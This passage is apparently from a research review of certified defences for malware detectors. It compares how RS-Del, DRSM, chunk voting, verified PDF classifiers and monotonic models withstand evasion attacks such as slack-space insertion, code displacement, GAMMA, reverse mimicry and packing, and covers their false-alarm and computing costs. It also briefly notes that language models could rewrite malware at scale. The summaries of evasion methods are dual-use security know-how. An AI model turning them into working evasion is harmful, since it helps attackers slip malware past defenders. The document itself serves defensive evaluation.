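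RS-Del argues that 128 bytes is still a meaningful size because 83% of the matches in its YARA test rested on fewer bytes than that. It concludes that an attacker could evade most of the rules with edits that small. RS-Del's certificate would hold even if the attacker overwrote all the bytes behind such a match.

The comparison shows that small edits can defeat signatures, but not that they can defeat a learned detector. It also measures the length of the matching bytes rather than the size of the edit an attacker needs. Changing one byte can break a signature, while a file that matches several rules may need edits in several places. The matches came from VTFeed files, for which the largest median radius Huang and colleagues reported was 68 bytes.

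### One block or many pieces

DRSM's certificate covers far more bytes than RS-Del's, but those bytes have to be in one block. Saha and colleagues sort their nine attacks by this criterion. Four change a single block, three change several, and two change bytes throughout the file. For example, slack space has a median of 34.7 KB, much less than 255 KB, but the gaps between sections can lie in several windows.

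Huang and colleagues object that research on malware evasion seldom limits attackers to one block, and that many published attacks change more than one. By contrast, Gibert and colleagues argue that attackers can't scatter changes freely, because most changes to a program's bytes would break it. Attackers usually put new content in particular places, so a defence built for random changes may not suit these attacks.

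Gibert and colleagues' own certificate allows several blocks and adds up the number of chunks each block can touch. For example, a 250,000-byte program is divided into 489 chunks of 512 bytes. An attacker might overwrite 17,200 bytes, about the median for displaced code, in one or more blocks of equal length.

| Blocks | Length of each | Chunks the attacker may touch | Malicious votes needed for a certificate |
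|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,200 bytes | 35 | 280 (57%) |
| 10 | 1,720 bytes | 50 | 295 (60%) |
| 100 | 172 bytes | 200 | 445 (91%) |
| 200 | 86 bytes | 400 | Impossible |

The number of changed bytes is the same in every row, but a certificate is easy to obtain when those bytes form one large block and impossible when they are split into 200 small ones. By the same calculation, 34.7 KB spread over five equal gaps would touch at most 75 chunks, and 320 votes, or 65%, would be enough for a certificate. Certifying against a real attack that displaces code would require a larger majority than the table shows, because such an attack also adds a new section.

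GAMMA's changes are too large for either kind of voting certificate to cover. The median change exceeds 255 KB and is more than eight times the length of a 250 KB program, far more than the insertion certificates allow.

### Why deleting more bytes doesn't close the gap

RS-Del could in principle certify larger changes by deleting more of each file. With a simple majority, its radius is at most the largest r for which p^r is at least one half. If q is the share of bytes that a copy keeps, then p = 1 − q, and taking logarithms gives

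−r ln(1 − q) ≤ ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

For small q, −ln(1 − q) is almost equal to q, so q can be at most about 0.69/r. Doubling the radius therefore halves the number of bytes left for the base classifier.

The next table applies this to a 1 MB file. The last column uses the lower threshold of 5% malicious votes, which replaces 0.69 with ln 20, or about 3.0. Both columns are calculated on the assumption that every copy receives a malicious vote and that there is no sampling error in this result.

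| Radius | Example of a change this size | Bytes left, simple majority | Bytes left, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 bytes | Either header attack | 5,000 | 22,000 |
| 688 bytes | Either header attack | 1,000 | 4,300 |
| 17.2 KB | Displaced code | 40 | 174 |
| 34.7 KB | Slack space | 20 | 86 |
| 2.10 MB | GAMMA | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Forty bytes are less than a tenth of one MalConv window. Accuracy on Sleipnir2 was already down to 83.7% when a typical file kept about 250 bytes. Keeping 1,250 bytes was enough for good accuracy on that dataset. To keep that many and still certify a change of 17.2 KB, the file would have to be about 31 MB long, or about 7 MB with the 5% threshold.

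A better proof can't remove this limit in general without using information about the base classifier. Suppose the base classifier votes benign on any copy that contains a byte with the value 200, and malicious otherwise. If the original file has no such byte, every copy of it gets a malicious vote. If the attacker changes r bytes to 200, a copy gets a malicious vote only when the deletion removes all r of them, which happens with probability p^r. For r above the limit, this probability is less than half, so the verdict changes.

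The limit comes from deleting each byte independently. A copy has to lose every altered byte, which becomes less likely as the number of altered bytes grows. Window voting avoids this problem by keeping neighbouring bytes together.

### Attacks on RS-Del beyond its radius

Huang and colleagues also tested whether RS-Del resists attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. They used 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed, ran each attack five times on each file, and counted it as a success if any attempt evaded detection. The deletion probability was 0.97, which limits the certified radius to 22 bytes. To save time, they used only 100 copies per vote during the direct attacks.

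The table gives attack success rates. In a direct attack, the attacker adapts the file to RS-Del. In a transferred attack, the attacker adapts it to ordinary MalConv and then submits the result to RS-Del. White-box attackers know the model's parameters, while black-box attackers can only query the model.

| Attack | Dataset | MalConv | RS-Del, direct | RS-Del, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced code, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
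| Displaced code, white-box | VTFeed | 94.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Slack space, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 57.9% | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| Slack space, white-box | VTFeed | 96.0% | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| DOS header, black-box | Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Header fields, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Header fields, black-box | VTFeed | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Displaced code, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
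| Displaced code, black-box | VTFeed | 10.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GAMMA, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 99.2% | 54.1% | 99.6% |
| GAMMA, black-box | VTFeed | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |

RS-Del often resists changes far larger than its certified radius, but this resistance isn't guaranteed. It did worse than ordinary MalConv against direct slack-space attacks on Sleipnir2 and against GAMMA on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues say the two header attacks tend to fall within their certificates, which is true of the detector with a 137-byte radius. But the detector they attacked can certify at most 22 bytes, too few to cover a 58-byte change to the DOS header.

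On Sleipnir2, GAMMA attackers who adapted their files to RS-Del succeeded 54.1% of the time, while those who transferred files without ever querying it succeeded 99.6% of the time. A direct attacker could have used the transferred files, so the achievable success rate against RS-Del is at least 99.6%, and the direct search missed many evasions. The 54.1% figure alone would have made RS-Del look like an improvement over MalConv.

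Huang and colleagues suspect that GAMMA and the slack-space attack overwhelm the malicious signal, much as spammers add harmless words to an email. A rough calculation supports this for GAMMA. If an attacker adds 2.10 MB to a 250 KB program, nearly nine in ten of the new file's bytes come from benign software. Random deletion leaves roughly the same proportion in the average copy.

The white-box attacks transfer poorly, probably because they rely on exact byte patterns that deletion destroys. GAMMA's benign sections still look benign after RS-Del deletes most of the bytes, so the attack loses little effectiveness.

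### Attacks on PDF features

Chen and colleagues tested their PDF classifiers against five attackers who don't have to obey any of the robustness properties. Two of them know the whole model but change only the PDF's feature list, so the altered list may not correspond to a working PDF.

One of these attackers follows the gradient and may insert or delete any path, for up to 200,000 steps.

| Model | Malware still detected at the end | Feature changes needed to evade on every file |
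|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 19 |
| Adversarial A+B | 0.32% | Not reached |
| Robust A | 0% | 36 |
| Robust D | 0.03% | Not reached |
| Robust A+B | 7.38% | Not reached |
| Robust A+B+E | 0% | 68 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that Robust A+B stays about seven percentage points ahead of the other models, but the attack still evades it on more than nine files in ten. The attack's result also stopped changing after only 60 steps, which suggests that the search got stuck, so a better search might evade the model on some of the remaining files.

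They then turned 495 of the altered feature lists back into PDFs and ran them in a sandbox, where most no longer did anything malicious. On average across all the neural networks, the attack produced a working evasion for 5.75% of the files. The rate was 1.2% for the ordinary network, zero for Robust A+B and 12.1% for Robust A+B+E. The attacker made no attempt to keep the exploit working, so the last figure doesn't mean that Robust A+B+E is weaker in practice.

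Against the monotonic tree models, the integer program that finds the smallest possible evasion succeeded on all 3,416 malicious test files. Six feature changes were enough for every file to evade the ten-tree model, and 15 were enough for the larger models. For a tenth of the files, two deletions were enough to evade the ten-tree model.

After 15 changes by the gradient attack, Robust A+B still detected 10.54% of the malware, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it's more robust than the monotonic models. But the comparison favours the neural network, because a gradient search can miss the closest evasion, while the integer program used against the monotonic models finds it if one exists. The integer program also always deleted the exploit, so none of its solutions was still malicious when Chen and colleagues converted it back into a PDF.

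### Attacks that keep the PDF malicious

An evolutionary attack avoids this problem by checking every variant in a sandbox. It mutates a malicious PDF through random insertions, deletions and replacements, and keeps the variants that are still malicious and have the most benign scores. The attacker sees the classifier's verdict and score but not its parameters. Chen and colleagues started from 495 malicious PDFs whose network activity their sandbox could recognise.

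| Model | Mutations needed to evade on every file | Feature changes needed to evade on every file |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2 | 133 |
| Adversarial A+B | 6 | 252 |
| Ensemble A+B | 7 | 300 |
| Robust A+B | 43 | 475 |

The paper's figure of 21 times more mutations is the ratio of 43 to 2, the numbers needed for the most difficult file to evade detection. For Robust A+B, the median was 11 mutations, and 15 were enough for 63% of the files. The most difficult file needed about six times as many mutations against Robust A+B as against the ensemble.

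The attack evaded all four models on every file. It took between three days and two weeks per model, or roughly 9 to 41 minutes per file, on a desktop computer running 32 virtual machines. An attacker who needs only one working variant could easily wait that long, but the time would matter more to someone who needs thousands of different files.

The same attack had little success against the monotonic models and Robust A+B+E. It discovered that deleting objects helped, but sometimes deleted the exploit too. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive attack for each kind of model:

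- Against the monotonic model with 100 trees, the attacker can move the exploit to another place where a PDF reader will run it. A single move cut detection to 29.7%, and ten feature changes were enough to evade the model on every file.
- Against Robust A+B, the attacker spreads insertions and deletions over different subtrees. This lowered the median number of mutations from 11 to 8.
- Against Robust A+B+E, the attacker does both. After three weeks, the model still detected 44% of the files.

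Chen and colleagues say that evading their verified model takes up to 10 times as many feature changes as evading the monotonic one, and 3.7 times as many mutations. They also report that the search against Robust A+B+E had stalled and would need improvement to evade the model fully, so the 44% for that model is not a lower limit on its robustness.

The number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because one inserted subtree can change hundreds of features at once. When the attack on Robust A+B became more efficient, the median number of mutations fell, but the median number of feature changes rose from 228 to 289.

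Subtree distance, which the certificates use, would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it for these variants. The number of mutations gives a rough upper limit, since each insertion, deletion or replacement normally changes one subtree. The variants that evaded the ordinary network were therefore at most about two subtrees away. For Robust A+B, the median variant could be up to 8 subtrees away under the adaptive attack, which targets different subtrees. Moving an exploit from /Root/OpenAction to /Root/Pages changes only two subtrees, but the certificates for Robust A+B don't cover it.

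### Starting from a harmless file

In reverse mimicry, the attacker puts malicious objects into a benign PDF instead of disguising a malicious one. Chen and colleagues did this with the payloads from their malware, and 250 of the resulting files still worked. The ordinary network, Adversarial A+B, Ensemble A+B and Robust A+B each missed all 250.

The monotonic model with 100 trees caught 48.8%, and Robust A+B+E caught 50.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this two-point lead as evidence that verified training generalises beyond the properties it trains for, but the lead is five files. The comparison with Robust A+B, which caught none, is more convincing because the main difference is that Robust A+B+E was trained against unlimited insertions.

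This attack needed no search and no access to the classifier. Its main drawback was that some payloads stopped working without other parts of the original PDF. The finished file can differ from the original malware almost everywhere, so the certificates don't cover it.

Certificates for benign files make this kind of attack easier. If DRSM-8 certifies a benign program against changes to a 255 KB block, an attacker can write malware into that block and the detector is guaranteed to still classify the program as benign. The attacker still has to make the altered program run. RS-Del's lower voting threshold reduces this risk because it shrinks the certified radius for benign files. A large certified radius on benign files is therefore not clearly an advantage for malware detection.

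### Packing, recompiling and rewriting

All the Windows attacks above start from a finished program and keep much of it. Malware authors can also produce a new file with the same behaviour, for example by using a packer, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores it in memory. Two unrelated sequences of 250,000 random bytes are more than 200,000 edits apart, so encrypting a program of that size can change it by more than 1,400 times RS-Del's 137-byte radius. Encryption would also leave almost no window of the original unchanged.

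The detector evaluates the packed program as a new file and may still classify it as malicious, with its own certified radius. But if the attacker packs the same program again with a different key, the result will lie outside that radius too.

Recompiling has a similar effect, because a small change to the source code can move functions and alter addresses throughout the program. Kargarnovin and colleagues' recompiled variants mostly evaded MalConv, whereas Giri and colleagues' unsmoothed tree ensemble caught nearly all the malware that a metamorphic engine had rewritten. A file that no certificate covers can therefore still be easy to detect if the features that the detector uses survive.

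A language model could rewrite malware at the source level, for instance by reorganising functions, replacing library calls or translating the program into another language. The compiled result would usually be far outside a byte-level radius. The same is true when a programmer rewrites the code, but a language model would let the attacker produce many versions with much less work. None of the attack tests on RS-Del, DRSM, the chunk detectors or the verified PDF classifiers includes malware rewritten in this way, so they don't show how often it would evade detection.

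A detector could try to undo such changes before it classifies a file. Binary normalisation, for example, converts equivalent programs into a common form. If it worked perfectly, all rewritten versions of a program would give the detector the same input, and a certificate wouldn't need to cover the differences between them. Huang and colleagues point out that normalisation can't fully undo displaced code, because an attacker can add conditions that always have the same outcome, and determining that outcome is NP-hard.

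They also suggest applying RS-Del to recordings of the system calls a program makes. The detector would delete entries from the recording, so it wouldn't have to run a damaged program. Packing and recompiling may leave most of these calls unchanged, which would make a radius of a few hundred edits more meaningful. But an attacker could still add or replace calls.

### Whether certificates make attacks more expensive

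Chen and colleagues argue that a certificate can hinder even attackers who make changes it does not cover. Complex attacks consist of simple steps, such as inserting or deleting an object. If no single step can evade the classifier, the attacker has to find a combination that can, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of steps. The increase from 2 mutations to 43 supports this argument.

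Huang and colleagues similarly argue that, for bytes, a larger radius should force the attacker to spend more time, because the edit distance grows roughly in line with the number of rounds in attacks that repeatedly make small local edits. This holds within one such attack but not across different attacks. GAMMA changes about 120 times as many bytes as displacing code does, but GAMMA files prepared against ordinary MalConv evaded RS-Del almost every time without querying it.

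The objection to both arguments is that attackers can choose the easiest method the certificate doesn't cover. They need only enough effort to produce the easiest working variant that the detector classifies as benign. A certificate rules out evasion within its radius, so it increases the effort needed only if the easiest evasion would otherwise have been within that radius. Even then, attackers need no more effort than the easiest evasion outside the radius takes.

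For example, suppose editing a header takes an attacker 1 unit of effort, adding benign sections takes 2, and displacing code takes 20. If all three evade the detector, a certificate that covers only the header edit raises the minimum effort needed for evasion from 1 to 2. To raise it to 20, the defender must also stop the added sections, perhaps with a monotonic detector whose features those sections can't lower.

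The PDF results fit this description. Robust A+B made the evolutionary attack much harder, but reverse mimicry evaded it on every file without any search. The monotonic trees withstood every insertion, but moving the exploit once evaded them on 70% of the files.

Smoothing can also make an attack that the certificate doesn't cover more likely to succeed. On Sleipnir2, the direct slack-space attack succeeded on 57.9% of files against ordinary MalConv and on 85.3% against RS-Del. To find out whether certification makes a detector harder to evade, a defender therefore also has to test the easiest attacks outside the certificate, on both the original detector and the certified one.

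## What the guarantees cost in false alarms and computing time

The table shows clean accuracy with and without the guarantee for one detector of each kind.

| Guarantee | Detector | Test files | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on randomly shortened copies | RS-Del, p = 0.995 | Sleipnir2 | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Votes by large windows | DRSM-8 | PACE, 2022 | 98.61% | 97.79% |
| Votes by small chunks | MalConv, 512-byte chunks | BODMAS, newest files, up to September 2020 | 96.96% | 96.06% |
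| Votes on altered feature lists | LightGBM | VirusShare malware, mixed benign files | 99.75% | 99.81% |
| Subtree edits in PDFs | Robust A+B | Contagio, 2013 or earlier | 99.95% | 99.74% |
| Trees restricted for verification | Large-spread forest, 101 trees, k = 0.015 | REWEMA | 98% | 88% |
| Monotonicity | Non-negative MalConv | PACE, 2022 | 98.61% | 88.36% |
| Five global properties | Spam-account classifier | Twitter accounts | – | True positive rate 5.4% lower |

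The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the datasets and decision rules differ. The files vary in age and source, and Gibert and colleagues left out everything above 1 MB. About half the files in Sleipnir2 and PACE are malicious, compared with 56% in Contagio. Huang and colleagues set a fixed false positive rate, while the window and chunk detectors classify by majority vote. RS-Del's larger loss of accuracy on VTFeed shows that the data alone can change the result.

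Two methods in the table, feature smoothing and non-negative MalConv, may have these drawbacks without providing a guarantee. The published radius for feature smoothing doesn't follow from its noise. For non-negative MalConv, Gibert and colleagues warn that non-negative weights give no protection in a network that ends in a softmax, which computes separate scores for "malicious" and "benign". A feature with a positive weight can then still raise the benign score. They found this fault in a non-negative MalConv released for a public competition. Saha and colleagues also describe MalConv as ending in a softmax, and in their tests GAMMA evaded the non-negative version more often than the plain one (45.5% against 24%).

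### From error rates to alarms

Accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor guide to the false alarm rate. DRSM-8 misclassifies 2.21% of its test files, so its false positive rate could be anywhere from 0, if all of those files are malware, to about 4.4%, if all are benign. A scanner that checks a million benign files a day would raise between 0 and 44,000 false alarms a day at those rates, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

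How serious this is depends on how much malware arrives with the benign files. The next table assumes a million benign files a day and either 10,000 or 1,000 malicious ones. The last two columns give precision, the share of alarms that are real malware. The boosted trees are those Incer and colleagues trained on VirusTotal scans.

| Detector | False positive rate | Malware detected | False alarms a day | Precision, 10,000 malicious | Precision, 1,000 malicious |
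|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PDF network | 0.07% | 99.97% | 700 | 93% | 59% |
| Robust A+B | 0.56% | 99.97% | 5,600 | 64% | 15% |
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89% | 99.97% | 18,900 | 35% | 5% |
| MalConv | 0.5% | 98.2% | 5,000 | 66% | 16% |
| RS-Del, p = 0.995 | 0.5% | 93.2% | 5,000 | 65% | 16% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.9% | 74.6% | 9,000 | 45% | 8% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 1.0% | 61.9% | 10,000 | 38% | 6% |

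Robust A+B detects as much malware as the ordinary PDF network but raises 4,900 more false alarms a day. Huang and colleagues set RS-Del and MalConv to the same false alarm rate, and at that rate RS-Del misses 500 more of every 10,000 malicious files than MalConv does.

An operator could trade false alarms against missed malware by changing the threshold, but that also changes which files are certified. Chen and colleagues certify a PDF when the lower bound on its margin is above zero. If the operator requires a margin of 2 before raising an alarm, only files whose lower bound is above 2 keep their certificate.

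With p = 0.97, RS-Del also abstained on 0.9% of the VTFeed files. At that rate, about 9,000 of every million files would need some other check, though drawing more copies should let RS-Del classify many of them.

Chunk votes may make alarms quicker to investigate, because they show an analyst which parts of a file the detector classifies as malicious. Gibert and colleagues plotted the chunk scores for files from two malware families, and files from the same family produced similar patterns. The plots are only a rough guide, because every chunk is given the whole file's label in training. The model therefore also learns to classify harmless library code as malicious when it comes from malware.

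### A false positive rate set on the test files

Huang and colleagues note that operators typically tune malware detectors to keep the false positive rate below a limit of 0.1% to 1%. In their own experiments, they adjusted the base classifier's threshold to get a rate of 0.5%. They set the threshold on the validation files for the attack experiments, but on the test files for the certification experiments.

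Sleipnir2 has 6,999 benign test files, so setting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% means choosing the threshold at which the detector flags about 35 of them. The resulting rate is therefore a choice, not a measurement. On new files of the same kind, the true rate could be between about 0.35% and 0.7% by chance alone, or 3,500 to 7,000 false alarms per million benign files. Choosing the threshold on the test files also hides any shift in scores between the validation and test files, because the threshold is fitted to the test scores.

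The resulting bias in the comparison with MalConv is probably small, since both detectors received the same treatment and only one number was fitted for each. A bigger concern is that the false-alarm rate could be very different on software from machines other than the one used for Sleipnir2, regardless of which files were used to set the threshold.

Small test sets also make very low false-alarm rates hard to measure. The PDF network flagged two of 2,698 files (0.07%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.27%. Robust A+B flagged 15, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.31% to 0.92%. These ranges don't overlap, so the increase is real, but its size is uncertain.

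### Classifying a file and certifying it

An operator has to classify every file, but certifying is optional. For some detectors the two steps take almost the same computing time, and for others the times differ greatly.

| Detector | Work to classify a file | Extra work to certify it |
|---|---|---|
| RS-Del | 1,000 shortened copies | 4,000 more copies |
| DRSM-8 | 8 windows | Comparing two vote counts |
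| 512-byte chunks | 489 chunks for a 250,000-byte file | Comparing two vote counts |
| Robust A+B | One pass through a small network | 42 regions for insertions within one subtree |
| Monotonic detector | One pass | None, because the proof covers the whole model |

RS-Del takes the most computing time. With p = 0.99, it took 8.8 seconds to classify a 1 MB file on a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card. Deleting bytes to make the 1,000 copies took 8.79 seconds on the main processor, and running MalConv on them took 0.04 seconds. Gibert and colleagues consider randomized smoothing too slow for real-time detection.

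Most of this delay looks avoidable. At p = 0.90, each copy keeps ten times as many bytes as at p = 0.99, yet deletion took only slightly longer, 10.4 seconds. The program therefore seems to go through the whole file for every copy. At p = 0.99, it could instead draw the positions of the roughly 10,000 bytes it keeps and skip the other 990,000. Huang and colleagues suggest running the deletion in parallel or on the graphics card.

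Certifying the Sleipnir2 test set with p = 0.95 took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds a file, while plain MalConv classified the same files in 5 minutes. Certifying VTFeed with p = 0.97 took 500 hours, or about 65 seconds a file, while MalConv took 4 minutes. VTFeed's files are typically about twice as long, which partly explains the longer time per file. On Sleipnir2, certification by deleting whole instructions took 140 hours, and certification by masking bytes took 210 hours because masked copies keep their full length.

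At 17 seconds per file, certifying a million files a day would require about 195 such machines running nonstop. One machine running plain MalConv could classify the same files in about six hours.

The easiest way to reduce computing time is to use fewer copies. The table below gives the radius for p = 0.995 when every copy used for the confidence bound receives the same vote. The times are for a 1 MB file at the measured speed and exclude the time spent on copies used to choose the verdict.

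| Copies | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89 bytes | 0.2 s |
| 100 | 126 bytes | 0.9 s |
| 1,000 | 137 bytes | 9 s |
| 4,000 | 137 bytes | 35 s |

The last 3,000 copies add nothing when a file's vote is unanimous, but when the vote is closer, a small sample leaves too much doubt about the true vote share. An operator could start with 100 copies and draw more only when needed, but the error calculation would have to allow for the repeated checks.

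For routine scanning, an operator can measure certified accuracy on a sample of files and then classify incoming files without certifying them. Certifying an incoming file has one use, which is to rule out that it is a close variant of malware the detector catches. If a file's benign verdict has a certified radius of 100 bytes, no such malware can be within 100 edits of the file, because that malware would also have a benign verdict.

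DRSM avoids the repeated sampling. Its windows together contain each byte of the input once, so the base classifier reads no more data than plain MalConv. By comparison, RS-Del's 1,000 copies of a 1 MB file contain 10 million bytes in total at p = 0.99. Saha and colleagues give no running times, but DRSM should take about as long as MalConv if the windows run together as a batch. Chunk voting also makes training less demanding, because the model processes only one chunk per file at a time. Gibert and colleagues note that the original MalConv needed eight graphics cards in a server that most research groups couldn't afford.

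On Sleipnir2, RS-Del converged after 50 passes through the training files (roughly 20 hours), compared with 15 passes (roughly 7 hours) for MalConv. On VTFeed, both took between 30 and 35 hours to converge.

Nearly all of the computing time for robust PDF detectors goes into training. On a desktop computer, Robust A took 11 minutes to train and Robust C took 25, while Robust B, Robust D, Robust A+B and Robust A+B+E each took more than an hour. The times differ because the number of regions differs. One-subtree insertion gives 288,414 training regions, compared with 30,655 for one-subtree deletion. At 50 regions per batch, 0.036 seconds per batch and 20 passes, the insertion regions alone take 69 minutes. At the same speed, checking the 143,472 insertion regions of the test files would take about two minutes.

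### Accuracy on newer files

Most of the accuracies above were measured on files from the same period as the training data. Huang and colleagues, for example, split both datasets at random, so their results don't show how the detector would perform a year later.

Gibert and colleagues split their files by date, with a validation group between the training and test periods. Comparing the validation and test results shows how much the loss in performance from chunk voting depends on the period.

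| Base network | Validation, plain | Validation, 512-byte chunks | Test, plain | Test, 512-byte chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 96.80% | 94.36% | 96.96% | 96.06% |
| MalConvGCT | 95.71% | 94.18% | 96.71% | 95.75% |
| AvastConv | 98.43% | 86.89% | 98.69% | 96.24% |

With AvastConv, another network that reads raw bytes, chunk voting lowers accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on the validation files but only 2.5 on the newer test files. All these files date from within a 14-month period. The plain networks' accuracy barely changes between the validation and test periods, so the certified version is less stable here, even though its accuracy happened to improve.

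Over longer gaps, drift can add far more false alarms than the guarantee did at the start. At the rate that Liu and colleagues measured on newer PDFs in 2025, Robust A+B+E would raise about 253,000 false alarms per million benign files. Uncertified detectors have the same problem, and the older MalConv model would raise about 122,000 at the rate that Saha and colleagues found on PACE. They suggest that benign software changes as companies release versions for newer editions of Windows.

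Herzog and colleagues' 2026 results for monotonic Android detectors also come from apps newer than the original training data, so those scores already reflect some drift.

Retraining helps with drift, but it invalidates the existing certificates, because each one applies to a single version of the model. The operator then has to repeat the certification or the proof, which takes minutes for the PDF network and days for RS-Del in its published form. A monotonic model regains its guarantee when it is retrained under the same constraint.

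### Use in products

The papers on RS-Del, DRSM, chunk voting and the verified PDF classifiers describe research prototypes and don't mention a product that uses them. Gibert and colleagues note that detectors based on extracted features are still the most common, so a certificate for a raw-byte network wouldn't apply to most existing systems. Monotonicity has come closest to practical use, since Microsoft has described monotonic models in its malware protection. It suits commercial scanners in one respect, because it adds no computation when a file arrives.
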